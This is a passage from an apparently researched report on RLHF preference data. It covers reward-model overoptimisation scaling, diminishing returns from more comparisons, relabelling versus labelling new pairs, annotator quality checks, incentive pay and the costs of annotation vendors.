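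Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned this observation into a measurable curve, and most later work on the subject starts from theirs. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against them, and used the gold model to measure the real improvement. When the smaller model picked the best of n responses, the gain was close to

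d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast errors eat into the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β, where it equals α² / 4β.

As an invented example, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The gain peaks at 1.0, when the reward model chooses among about 150 responses. If more data lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to about 1,400 responses. With the original reward model, choosing among 1,400 responses gives a gain of only 0.94, less than the 1.0 from choosing among 150. Lowering β therefore makes each amount of optimisation more effective and also lets the developer optimise harder.

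In the experiments, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve it. Extra passes may be more useful for today's models. Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that a second pass sometimes helps, and eight of their 18 best reward models had trained for two passes.

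The timing of comparisons also matters. For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the curve d × (α − β log d). If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one stage to five adds 1.6βd, and going from five to ten adds another 0.7βd. This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes α and β stay the same throughout, but it gives a reason to spread a fixed number of comparisons over several rounds.

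### The best of many draws

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows between the policy and its starting point.

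They model training as picking the best of a set of random draws. Suppose the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that picks at random gets an average response. The best of 10 responses is about 1.5σ above average, the best of 100 about 2.5σ, the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9σ. As the number of draws n grows, this figure approaches σ√(2 log n). Each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the previous one because exceptional responses become so rare.

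M comparisons involve at most 2M sampled responses, and in this simplified model they provide no information about any others, so even a perfect learner can't do better than the best of those 2M.

The allowed KL divergence from the starting policy separately limits the gain. If the starting policy picks evenly among n responses, always picking the best one requires a divergence of log n, so a divergence budget of K allows picking the best of about e^K responses. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

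A developer can come close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons and reveals the full ranking, including the best response. In general, M comparisons can rank about √(2M) responses. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so for large M the gain is at least about 70 per cent of the ceiling. Random errors don't change the form of the result, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out in its share of wins.

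The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in step with log M. A smaller K leaves some of what the reward model learned from the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies raising K by only about 2.3, whatever the dataset's original size.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B gold reward model in place of annotators. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena and had a 4B model write 600 responses to each. The gold model compared 300 separate pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons in total. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers averaged the gold scores of the chosen responses for each number of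 candidates and recorded the highest average.

For the 0.6B model, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1 per cent for one proportional to M. The results therefore rule out anything close to steady returns. They are much weaker evidence for √log M over a plain logarithm, which accounted for 99.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With clean labels, though, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models.

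The choice between the two curves matters little in practice. If both matched the results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going from 300,000 to 30 million would add less under either curve than going from 600 to 300,000 did. The further gain would be 59 per cent as large under √log M and 74 per cent as large under a plain logarithm.

The researchers repeated the test with noisy labels. They drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, so labels for close pairs were often wrong, and 33.6 per cent of all labels differed from the clean ones. The same curve still accounted for about 95 to 96 per cent of the variation in the 0.6B and 1.7B models' results. This shows that returns diminish in much the same way when a third of the labels are wrong. The errors may still have lowered performance, because a curve can keep its shape at a lower level.

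The labels were simulated, so their errors didn't reflect human habits. If the gold model overvalued long answers, the experiment would count that as true quality. The researchers selected from finished responses, or reweighted them to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, rather than training any policies. They list human preferences and real policy training as the next things to test.

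### How little a tenfold increase adds

The table shows what the formula implies when K is large enough that the comparisons are the limiting factor. The unit is arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the steps matter.

| Comparisons | √log M | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.01 | 0.30 |

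Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds slightly less improvement than the one before but takes ten times as much annotation time. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons takes 300 hours at two minutes a pair. Going from 100,000 to a million takes 30,000 hours and adds about four fifths as much improvement, so the average gain per hour is about 125 times lower. Meta could see no plateau at a million comparisons while other researchers saw little point in going past a few thousand because the line keeps rising on a logarithmic scale but is almost flat when plotted against hours of work.

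Flat returns also make label accuracy less important, provided the errors are random. In the earlier 1,000-hour example, the quick labels with a fifth flipped were equivalent to 10,800 clean ones under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, and the careful labels to 4,800. But √log M is 3.05 for the quick labels and 2.91 for the careful ones, a difference of little more than a third of what a tenfold increase in labels would add. A developer with thousands of comparisons can therefore choose somewhat wrongly between quick and careful labeling without losing much.

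### Better reward models, similar policies

Meta's Llama 2 team assumed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model would directly improve the chat model. That seems to hold when the reward model only picks among finished responses. It held much less well when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, since reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced policies that performed about equally well. The square-root-logarithm results come from picking and reweighting, so they may overstate how much extra comparisons improve a trained policy.

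Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers to a prompt. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, but it gives the policy much less reason to change. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

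V^(−1/3),

where V is the average variance of the scores across the policy's own responses. If V is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles.

The reward model has to distinguish between the responses that the policy being trained is likely to write. Multiplying every score by ten would not achieve this, since developers commonly rescale rewards anyway. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate reward model sometimes worked better than training on the gold reward itself, because the less accurate model's scores were further apart. Extra comparisons between other models' responses can therefore improve a reward model's benchmark score without making it more useful for training the policy.

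In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) directly observed the gap between reward model and policy. They trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, using reward models trained on both human preferences and answers marked right or wrong. The reward rose throughout training, but results in mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off. Using four responses per prompt, PPO raised a 9B policy's average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9B reward model, and to 53.5 with a 32B one. These gains were much smaller than those from using the same reward models to pick the best of several responses.

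Larger policies also gained less. With a fixed 32B reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9B policy to 1.9 per cent for a 200B one. On a test of general preferences, the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one, which Hou and colleagues suggest may have fitted noise in the preference data. If so, label quality could matter more as reward models grow, although they didn't test this by cleaning the labels.

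The paper, often cited as a reason to doubt the value of scale in RLHF, reports diminishing returns in policy training, but its reward models kept improving with more data. A developer whose policy has stopped improving should therefore check whether the reward model can still pick out the better responses from the policy's own output. If it can, the problem is probably in policy training, and paying for more comparisons is unlikely to solve it.

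### New prompts or more pairs per prompt?

The same number of comparisons can cover many prompts or few. Hou and colleagues separated the effects of adding prompts and adding responses per prompt for reward models in mathematics. In one series of experiments, they kept all 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. For the same total amount of data, more questions consistently gave better results than more solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model chose among 64 answers than among four. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not fully apply to judgments of taste.

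Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, therefore covered only two prompts, while an ordinary preference dataset of that size might cover several hundred. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt could plausibly start higher on the curve than they did. Their results also don't show how much a 301st comparison on an old prompt would have added, probably less than the first comparison on a new one.

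The amount of data needed also depends on how much the model has to infer from it. *CDRRM* (2026) trains an AI judge that receives written criteria for each prompt along with the responses. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, but little more with up to 20,000. The separate model that writes the criteria scored 85.6 after 1,000 samples and only 86.0 after 12,000. An ordinary reward model has to infer what people like and dislike from thousands of their choices, whereas a judge that is given the criteria only has to apply them. Some of the money for a very large set of comparisons might therefore be better spent on writing down what makes a good answer.

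## Is it better to label a pair again or to label a new one?

A developer who has labelled 10,000 pairs once and can afford 20,000 more labels could label 20,000 new pairs or label each old pair twice more. New pairs give the reward model prompts and responses it hasn't trained on, while relabelling corrects mistakes. The better choice depends mostly on how often annotators err and how much a new pair costs to prepare.

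### The budget calculation

Let c₀ be the cost of preparing a pair, which means getting a prompt and generating two responses, and let c₁ be the cost of one label. Then n pairs with r labels each cost

n(c₀ + r·c₁).

The simplest way to combine several labels is a majority vote. If three annotators each err with probability ε, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

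The first term is the chance that exactly two annotators are wrong, and the second is the chance that all three are. With a flip rate of 25 per cent, the majority is wrong 15.6 per cent of the time. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule for random errors, one vote is worth 0.25 of a clean label and the majority verdict is worth 0.47. The same three votes spread over three pairs are worth 0.75 in total, so if new pairs are free, it is better to label new ones.

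Relabelling can still be better when pairs are expensive to produce, because three labels on one pair need only one prompt. If a pair costs c₀ to produce and each label costs c₁, the value per unit of cost is 0.47 / (c₀ + 3c₁) with three labels and 0.25 / (c₀ + c₁) with one. Three labels give more value per unit of cost when c₀ is more than about 1.25 times c₁.

| Flip rate | Majority of three is wrong | Value of one vote | Value of the majority | Relabelling wins if c₀/c₁ is above |
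|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The break-even ratio is high for accurate annotators because they make few errors for a majority vote to correct. It falls as annotators become less accurate, but never below 0.6.

Suppose annotators take three minutes to write the prompt for a pair and two minutes to judge the pair each time. At a 25 per cent flip rate, in 1,000 hours they can label 12,000 pairs once, equivalent to 3,000 clean labels, or 6,667 pairs three times, equivalent to about 3,150. If writing the prompt takes only one minute, labelling new pairs is better, giving the equivalent of 5,000 clean labels compared with about 4,050 for labelling each pair three times.

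Relabelling costs less if a third label is collected only when the first two disagree. The verdict is the same as with three labels every time, but at a 25 per cent flip rate the first two agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs, so the average pair needs about 2.4 labels. The break-even ratio falls from 1.25 to about 0.54. However, the third annotator has to wait for the other two, which delays on-policy data.

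### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose all annotators mislabel the same tenth of the pairs, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more authoritative, and random errors on the other pairs keep the overall flip rate at 25 per cent. A majority of three is then wrong 16.7 per cent of the time, and the break-even ratio rises to about 1.6. If annotators favour long answers on every pair, neither relabelling pairs nor labelling new ones corrects this bias.

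It also assumes that every pair is equally informative. A new pair is worth less if its prompt nearly repeats an old one. An old pair may be worth labeling again if it covers a rare but important topic, such as drug interactions, on which the developer has few other prompts.

When annotators write their own prompts, as Llama 2's did, c₀ rises, which favours relabelling, other things equal. But the second label on such a pair may be both slower and less accurate than the first, because the second annotator would have to read a conversation the first already knew and guess what its author wanted. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) similarly consider chatbot users the best judges of answers to their own questions.

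Long responses raise c₁, because each new annotator has to read everything again. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation had 2,638 characters before the final responses, which averaged 1,695 characters each. Each annotator therefore read about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, compared with about 3,700 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference. Labeling time can also vary widely within one project, from ten seconds to five minutes per pair for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. If a prompt takes three minutes to write, c₀/c₁ is 18 for the quickest of those labels and 0.6 for the slowest. The pairs that are quickest to label are often the obvious ones, though, and seldom need a second label.

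With a large dataset, choosing wrongly between relabelling a pair and labelling a new one matters as little as choosing wrongly between quick and careful labels. At a 25 per cent flip rate, 30,000 labels are worth 7,500 clean ones if each is on a separate pair, and about 4,700 if each pair gets three. On the √log M curve, that difference is only about a fifth of the gain from a tenfold increase in labels.

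### What older crowdsourcing experiments found

The cost formula comes from research on crowdsourcing, where the same problem arose long before RLHF. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, separated the cost of obtaining an example from the cost of labelling it, because online marketplaces had made labels cheap while examples could still be expensive. They simulated annotators of known accuracy on 12 datasets and trained decision trees on the resulting labels.

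When obtaining an example cost three times as much as a label and 40 per cent of labels were wrong, five labels per example beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the twelfth. This agrees with the (1 − 2ε)² rule, under which five labels are better than one at that error rate if an example costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label.

Their results fit the rule less well when examples are free, in which case the rule always favours labelling new ones. On a mushroom dataset with 20 per cent of labels wrong and 50 examples to start from, labelling new examples was better. But with 40 per cent wrong and 100 examples to start from, relabelling the old ones was better. Sheng and colleagues explain that cleaner labels could still improve accuracy, and that relabelling can be better once more examples of the same quality no longer help much. The rule assumes that a model averages out random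 errors, which a decision tree may do poorly. A reward model that memorises individual wrong labels might have the same problem.

They also tested which examples to relabel, starting with three labels per example, 40 per cent of them wrong. Choosing the examples with the most mixed votes worked badly in the long run, because it kept sending labels to the same few examples and never revisited those with unanimous but wrong votes. A better method combined uncertainty estimated from the votes with uncertainty estimated from the predictions of a model trained on the data. It averaged 79.5 per cent accuracy across the datasets, against 73.7 when every example received labels in turn. A developer who relabels preference pairs should probably select them in a similar way.

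Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make the strongest case for single labels. Standard methods estimate an annotator's reliability by comparing labels on the same item, so with one label per item every annotator looks perfect. Their method compares each annotator with a model instead:

1. Train a model on all the labels.
2. Treat its predictions as provisional right answers and estimate how often each annotator departs from them.
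3. Give more weight to labels from reliable annotators and train again.

Two rounds were enough for a large improvement. In a simulation with ten kinds of image, a fifth of the annotators were always right and the rest guessed. With the total number of labels fixed, a standard method improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, but the new method did best with one. One label per image was also best with a total of 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, a large image collection, and with 35,000 real labels from annotators who marked the objects in photographs.

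In the accompanying theory, labelling each pair once is optimal when annotators are right at least 82.5 per cent of the time. This threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, and in the experiments single labels did better even when annotators were much less accurate. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be right about 84 per cent of the time, just above the threshold.

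This is hard to apply to preference data for two reasons. The theory and experiments treat unlabelled examples as free, and each annotator has to label enough of them for the model to judge that person's reliability. Also, an annotator who often disagrees with a reward model may just have unusual taste, which wouldn't explain a disagreement about whether an image contains a dog.

Still, similar methods do work on preferences. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators during training. It raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 41.1 per cent, from 36.7 per cent with ordinary DPO. However, MultiPref has four labels per pair, so this result doesn't test whether the method works with only one.

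Cai and Li estimate users' attentiveness from one label per pair by always comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. If attentive users choose the stronger model 70 per cent of the time, somebody who chooses it 50 per cent of the time over a hundred comparisons is probably clicking at random. The method requires an estimate of the rate for attentive users, which Cai and Li suggest experts could provide by labelling a few dozen pairs. It could also misclassify a user who prefers the weaker model's style as careless.

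### Recent evidence from other kinds of data

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, compared spreading labels evenly with concentrating them on fewer items. They used lines of dialogue that three annotators had each labeled for emotion. A model received some of the labels for one line and predicted how the annotators would label the next. The budget ranged from an average of half a label per line to two and a half. One strategy spread the labels evenly across all lines, while the other used all three labels for some lines and none for the rest. Spreading did better in all 15 combinations of budget and dataset, and significantly better in 14.

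This result supports wide coverage, but it doesn't directly test single labels. With a budget of two labels per line, for example, spreading the labels means labelling every line twice. Predicting the emotions in the next line is also quite different from training a reward model.

A second experiment in the same work bears more directly on relabelling. Wen and colleagues measured how much each label on a line helped to predict how another annotator would label it. Across the three datasets, the second label reduced prediction error only 32 to 38 per cent as much as the first did.

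*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, when labels are expensive, covering more queries improves document-search models more than marking more documents per query. This resembles the advantage of new prompts over extra responses in reward modelling, although it concerns labels on several documents rather than repeated opinions on the same one.

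### Why collect three to five labels anyway?

NVIDIA's practice goes against most of this evidence. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and used the rounded average of the three closest scores, as they had for HelpSteer2-Preference. Scores ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the team dropped any pair whose three closest scores differed by more than two points.

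Keeping the closest three scores differs from taking a majority vote or averaging all the scores. If five people give 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2, the procedure keeps the first three and records "much better". The average of all five is 1, or "slightly better". The procedure works well if the two dissenters misread the responses, but it hides their view if they had a good reason for it.

The final labels have a weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to this filtering. But the prompts came from public collections of chatbot conversations, so c₀ was probably low. The 40,476 pairs took at least 120,000 judgements, enough to label about three times as many pairs once each. The reward models trained on this data were very good, but none was trained on single labels for comparison, so we can't tell whether the repeated labels were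 worth the extra judgements.

No published experiment appears to have compared reward models trained on single and repeated human preference labels with the same total budget. Zhang and colleagues compared majority verdicts with individual labels, but on the same pairs. *iREPO* (2024) reports almost no change when the number of AI annotators per pair rose from 5 to 21, but the larger groups also cost more. MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, would allow a reasonable test. Kaufmann and colleagues already train on one randomly chosen label per pair, and a researcher could compare this with training on all four labels for a quarter of the pairs.

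### What several labels reveal

Repeated labels let a developer measure how often labellers agree, and a sample of the pairs is enough. If two people label the same 500 pairs and agree on 70 per cent of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, those second labels add less than 2 per cent to the labelling cost.

Repeated labels also make test results easier to interpret. With a 25 per cent flip rate, a perfect reward model would match only 75 per cent of single test labels, and a developer might waste months trying to improve it. Taking the majority of five labels raises that ceiling to about 90 per cent. Discussion may work even better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65 to 80 per cent of summary comparisons,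 depending on difficulty, and on about 95 per cent after discussing them. Some of that increase may come from people giving way to a colleague, but discussion is still a useful check for a few hundred test pairs.

Several votes can also serve as a soft label, which records how the votes were split. If a share q of annotators chose response B, the loss is

−q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap),

where the gap is B's score minus A's. For a 3–1 split, this is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, whereas a majority label would keep pushing the gap wider. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses such shares to represent differences of opinion, and had to leave out comparisons with only one label.

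Keeping the vote split also preserves information that a majority vote discards. For three votes and a 25 per cent flip rate, it raises the value of a pair from 0.47 to about 0.52 of a clean label and lowers the break-even ratio from 1.25 to about 0.87. The benefit is larger with worse annotators, which fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that keeping the split helped when 40 per cent of labels were wrong but not when 20 per cent were.

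The number of votes a soft label needs depends on its purpose. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares results with 3 to 100 annotators per item and finds that different measures of performance stop improving at different numbers of annotators.

Knowing how people voted also helps a developer choose a training set. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons from OpenAI's data. The set with a range of agreement levels gave the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement clearly gave the least accurate one. All four sets came from comparisons that several people had already judged, so the result doesn't justify buying those extra judgements for every pair.

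Three votes are too few to show whether people really disagree about a pair. In OpenAI's data, 22 people judged one pair of summaries and split 11–11, while the vote on another pair was 22–0. If the population is split 60–40 on a pair, three annotators will still agree unanimously 28 per cent of the time. If a pair has a right answer but each annotator has a 25 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one, the three will disagree 56 per cent of the time. To distinguish real disagreement from careless labelling, a developer would do better to collect 30 labels on each of 100 pairs than three on each of 1,000.

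## How is careful annotation obtained, and what does it cost?

A developer can lower the flip rate by choosing annotators well, giving them clear instructions, checking their work and paying them to be careful. Each of these raises the price of a label, and the developer has to spend some of the money before getting any usable labels.

### From vendor to weekly batch

Developers often buy comparisons from a company that recruits and manages annotators, such as Scale AI or Surge AI. Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side. Contacts help in finding a vendor, because vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour customers who are well known or have large budgets. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a new customer. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer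 to release the data, which may be one reason so little human preference data is public.

The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. For the egg question, the instructions might specify whether a dull but accurate answer beats a friendly one with a small error. Without such a rule, two careful annotators can disagree, and checking their work more often won't help. The buyer also has to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and postponing is difficult once the vendor has planned its workforce.

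Lambert gives the example of a six-week contract that costs about $500,000, which he considers small. In the first weeks, the buyer examines the early labels and reports problems so that the vendor can adjust the work, and then the batches grow. Buyers discard a larger share of early data than of later data because of quality problems. They also need a working training pipeline before the first delivery, because otherwise they learn too late what to ask the vendor to change.

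Suppose the $500,000 buys 100,000 comparisons at $5 each. If 10,000 arrive in the first two weeks and the developer discards half of them, each usable one costs $10. If the developer then discards a tenth of the other 90,000, each usable one costs $5.56, and the average for the whole contract is $5.81. Keeping the early batches small therefore limits how much money a misunderstanding can waste.

Touvron and colleagues observed that demonstrations from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Vendors who recruit and instruct people differently will probably also differ in the comparisons they deliver. A buyer could check this fairly cheaply by sending the same few hundred pairs to two vendors before signing a large contract.

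Meta's spending on preference data for Llama 2 is uncertain. In a 2023 blog post on the model's release, Lambert estimated the cost from market rates, then added a correction that the estimate was off by a factor of two because it counted prompts instead of comparisons. The corrected post still has a figure of about $25 million in one place and $20 million beside "$8million+" in another, apparently the old figure and the new one. Halving the larger figures, or taking the smallest as it stands, gives a range of $8 million to $12.5 million, or roughly $6 to $9 for each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons.

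### Finding out who is paying attention

Vendors screen annotators before they start. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, interviews applicants with an AI system, checks their backgrounds and has them install monitoring software, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on its workers. These measures have limits. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened group. Monitoring software can show that somebody was at the computer, but not that they read both responses.

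The alternative is to check the labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and the related *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) model what a check has to detect. In one version of the model, which appears in both papers, an annotator gives a pair full attention with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. Half of the random choices are wrong, so careless labelling adds a flip rate of (1 − η)/2. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, a label on a close pair is then worth η² of a clean one. If an annotator pays attention to four pairs in five, each of these labels is worth 0.64 of a clean one. The developer can't see η and has to estimate it.

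A golden question is a pair with a known answer, hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that the answer must be nearly certain, because if attentive people split evenly on a pair, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the annotator made an effort. The pair must also look like the others, or annotators will make an effort only on the golden questions. The team suggests using a reward model to select the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90 per cent of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Some of the selected answers could still be wrong, so the team recommends that experts make the final selection.

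The 90 people in the experiment came from Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Each judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of them golden. Half the participants saw golden pairs that looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both golden pairs right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

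| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, participants who passed | Accuracy, participants who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both checks separated better annotators from worse ones, the ordinary-looking questions by 11 points and the instructions by 7. But with 45 people answering seven questions in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus makes people more careful. All the pairs also had fairly clear answers, and an annotator who skims can get those right but still guess on close pairs, where careful labels are most valuable.

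### Audits and repeated questions

In an audit, an expert relabels a sample of the annotator's pairs. This works poorly when preferences are divided. If 70 per cent of attentive people would choose B on a typical pair, and so would 70 per cent of experts, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert only 58 per cent of the time, while someone tossing a coin agrees 50 per cent of the time. If the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error each way, telling those two annotators apart takes about 420 audited labels, and telling a fully attentive annotator from one with η = 0.8 takes about 10,000.

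Real datasets pose the same problem. On three of the four that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a reliable audit needs 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the auditor knows exactly how people's preferences divide on each pair. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo several hundred of them. A developer who can afford that could have the experts do the labelling instead.

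The paper's alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and count how often they repeat their choice. The probability of a repeat is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that even a fully attentive annotator answers at random the second time. This avoids the problem of differing tastes, because it compares annotators only with themselves. In one set of calculations the team sets δ at 0.02. A fully attentive annotator then repeats 99 per cent of choices and one with η = 0.8 repeats 89 per cent, so about 50 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart.

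People may be much less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants made the same choice only 68 per cent of the time after three days. If they were fully attentive, δ was 0.64, and telling the same two annotators apart would take nearly 2,000 repeated pairs. A shorter interval would probably improve consistency, though partly because people would remember their answers. Repeated pairs also can't expose a consistent shortcut, since an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it will give the same answer every time. Swapping the order of the responses catches people who always click on the first one, but detecting a preference for length requires golden questions in which the shorter response is clearly better.

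### Should pay depend on the checks?

Both papers treat pay as a problem of hidden effort. The developer wants annotators to work carefully, which takes effort, but can base their pay only on the results of checks. A simple scheme adds a bonus for anyone who passes, say, 90 checks out of 100. An annotator who would normally pass 97 can relax a little and still be almost certain of the bonus. Effort therefore falls towards the threshold, until relaxing further would put the bonus at too much risk. Near the threshold, some reasonably careful annotators miss the bonus through bad luck. Since people dislike uncertain pay, the developer has to offer more on average to keep them.

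With n checks, the developer's loss compared with being able to see effort directly shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n log n).

If pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which Liu, Wang and colleagues prove is the fastest possible rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42 per cent of its original size under the bonus scheme and to 25 per cent under proportional pay. These rates don't show which scheme is better when there are few checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues say the bonus scheme's threshold gives the developer clearer control over the minimum effort. Neither team compared the two schemes on real annotators, so the case for proportional pay is still theoretical.

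### Do experts give better labels?

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers because two of each annotated every one of its 10,461 pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the experts held graduate degrees in the relevant field. Agreement among all four annotators was low, with Zhang and colleagues reporting a weighted kappa of 0.268, compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

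The two experts agreed on only half of the pairs. On those pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other about 55 per cent of the time (calculated from Jha's counts). Where both groups were unanimous, they chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of cases, and in another 14.4 per cent one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Jha treats the 9.2 per cent as a minimum because unanimous pairs tend to be easier.

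Experts can differ from other experts just as much. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a set of conversations that both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time. So part of the apparent skill gap in MultiPref may only reflect differences in what the groups prefer. MultiPref has no independent record of which response was right, so its data can't be used to check this.

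The (1 − 2ε)² rule limits how much an expert's label is worth. If crowdworkers flip 25 per cent of labels at random, each of their labels is worth a quarter of a clean one, so even a perfect expert label can replace only four of theirs and isn't worth buying at more than four times the price. On a subject where crowdworkers flip 40 per cent, a perfect label is worth 25 of theirs. Experts are therefore most useful where crowdworkers are close to guessing, or where they share a misconception that more of their labels would only reinforce.

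### What laboratories pay

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists advertised pay for expert work of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30 per cent of Prolific's participants.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally of advertisements from 7 November to 4 December 2026, puts the median advertised rate at $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Rates vary widely between platforms. In the category covering law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the jobs probably differ, but a high rate doesn't guarantee a particular level of skill. The tally covers all kinds of AI training work, and people may not earn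 the advertised rates.

Developers pay more for annotation than annotators receive. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays figures from The Information on Mercor's accounts. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that ratio, a developer pays about $1.50 for every dollar an annotator earns.

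Much of this money now goes to work other than comparing responses. According to 凤凰网, models trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for professional work, except in coding, where software can check whether a program runs. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in other fields. One Mercor worker, whom the feature calls Katya, joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, and each task took hours. Work closer to traditional annotation still exists, and Katya's next assignment was to rate a chatbot's conversations for tone and how well it followed instructions.

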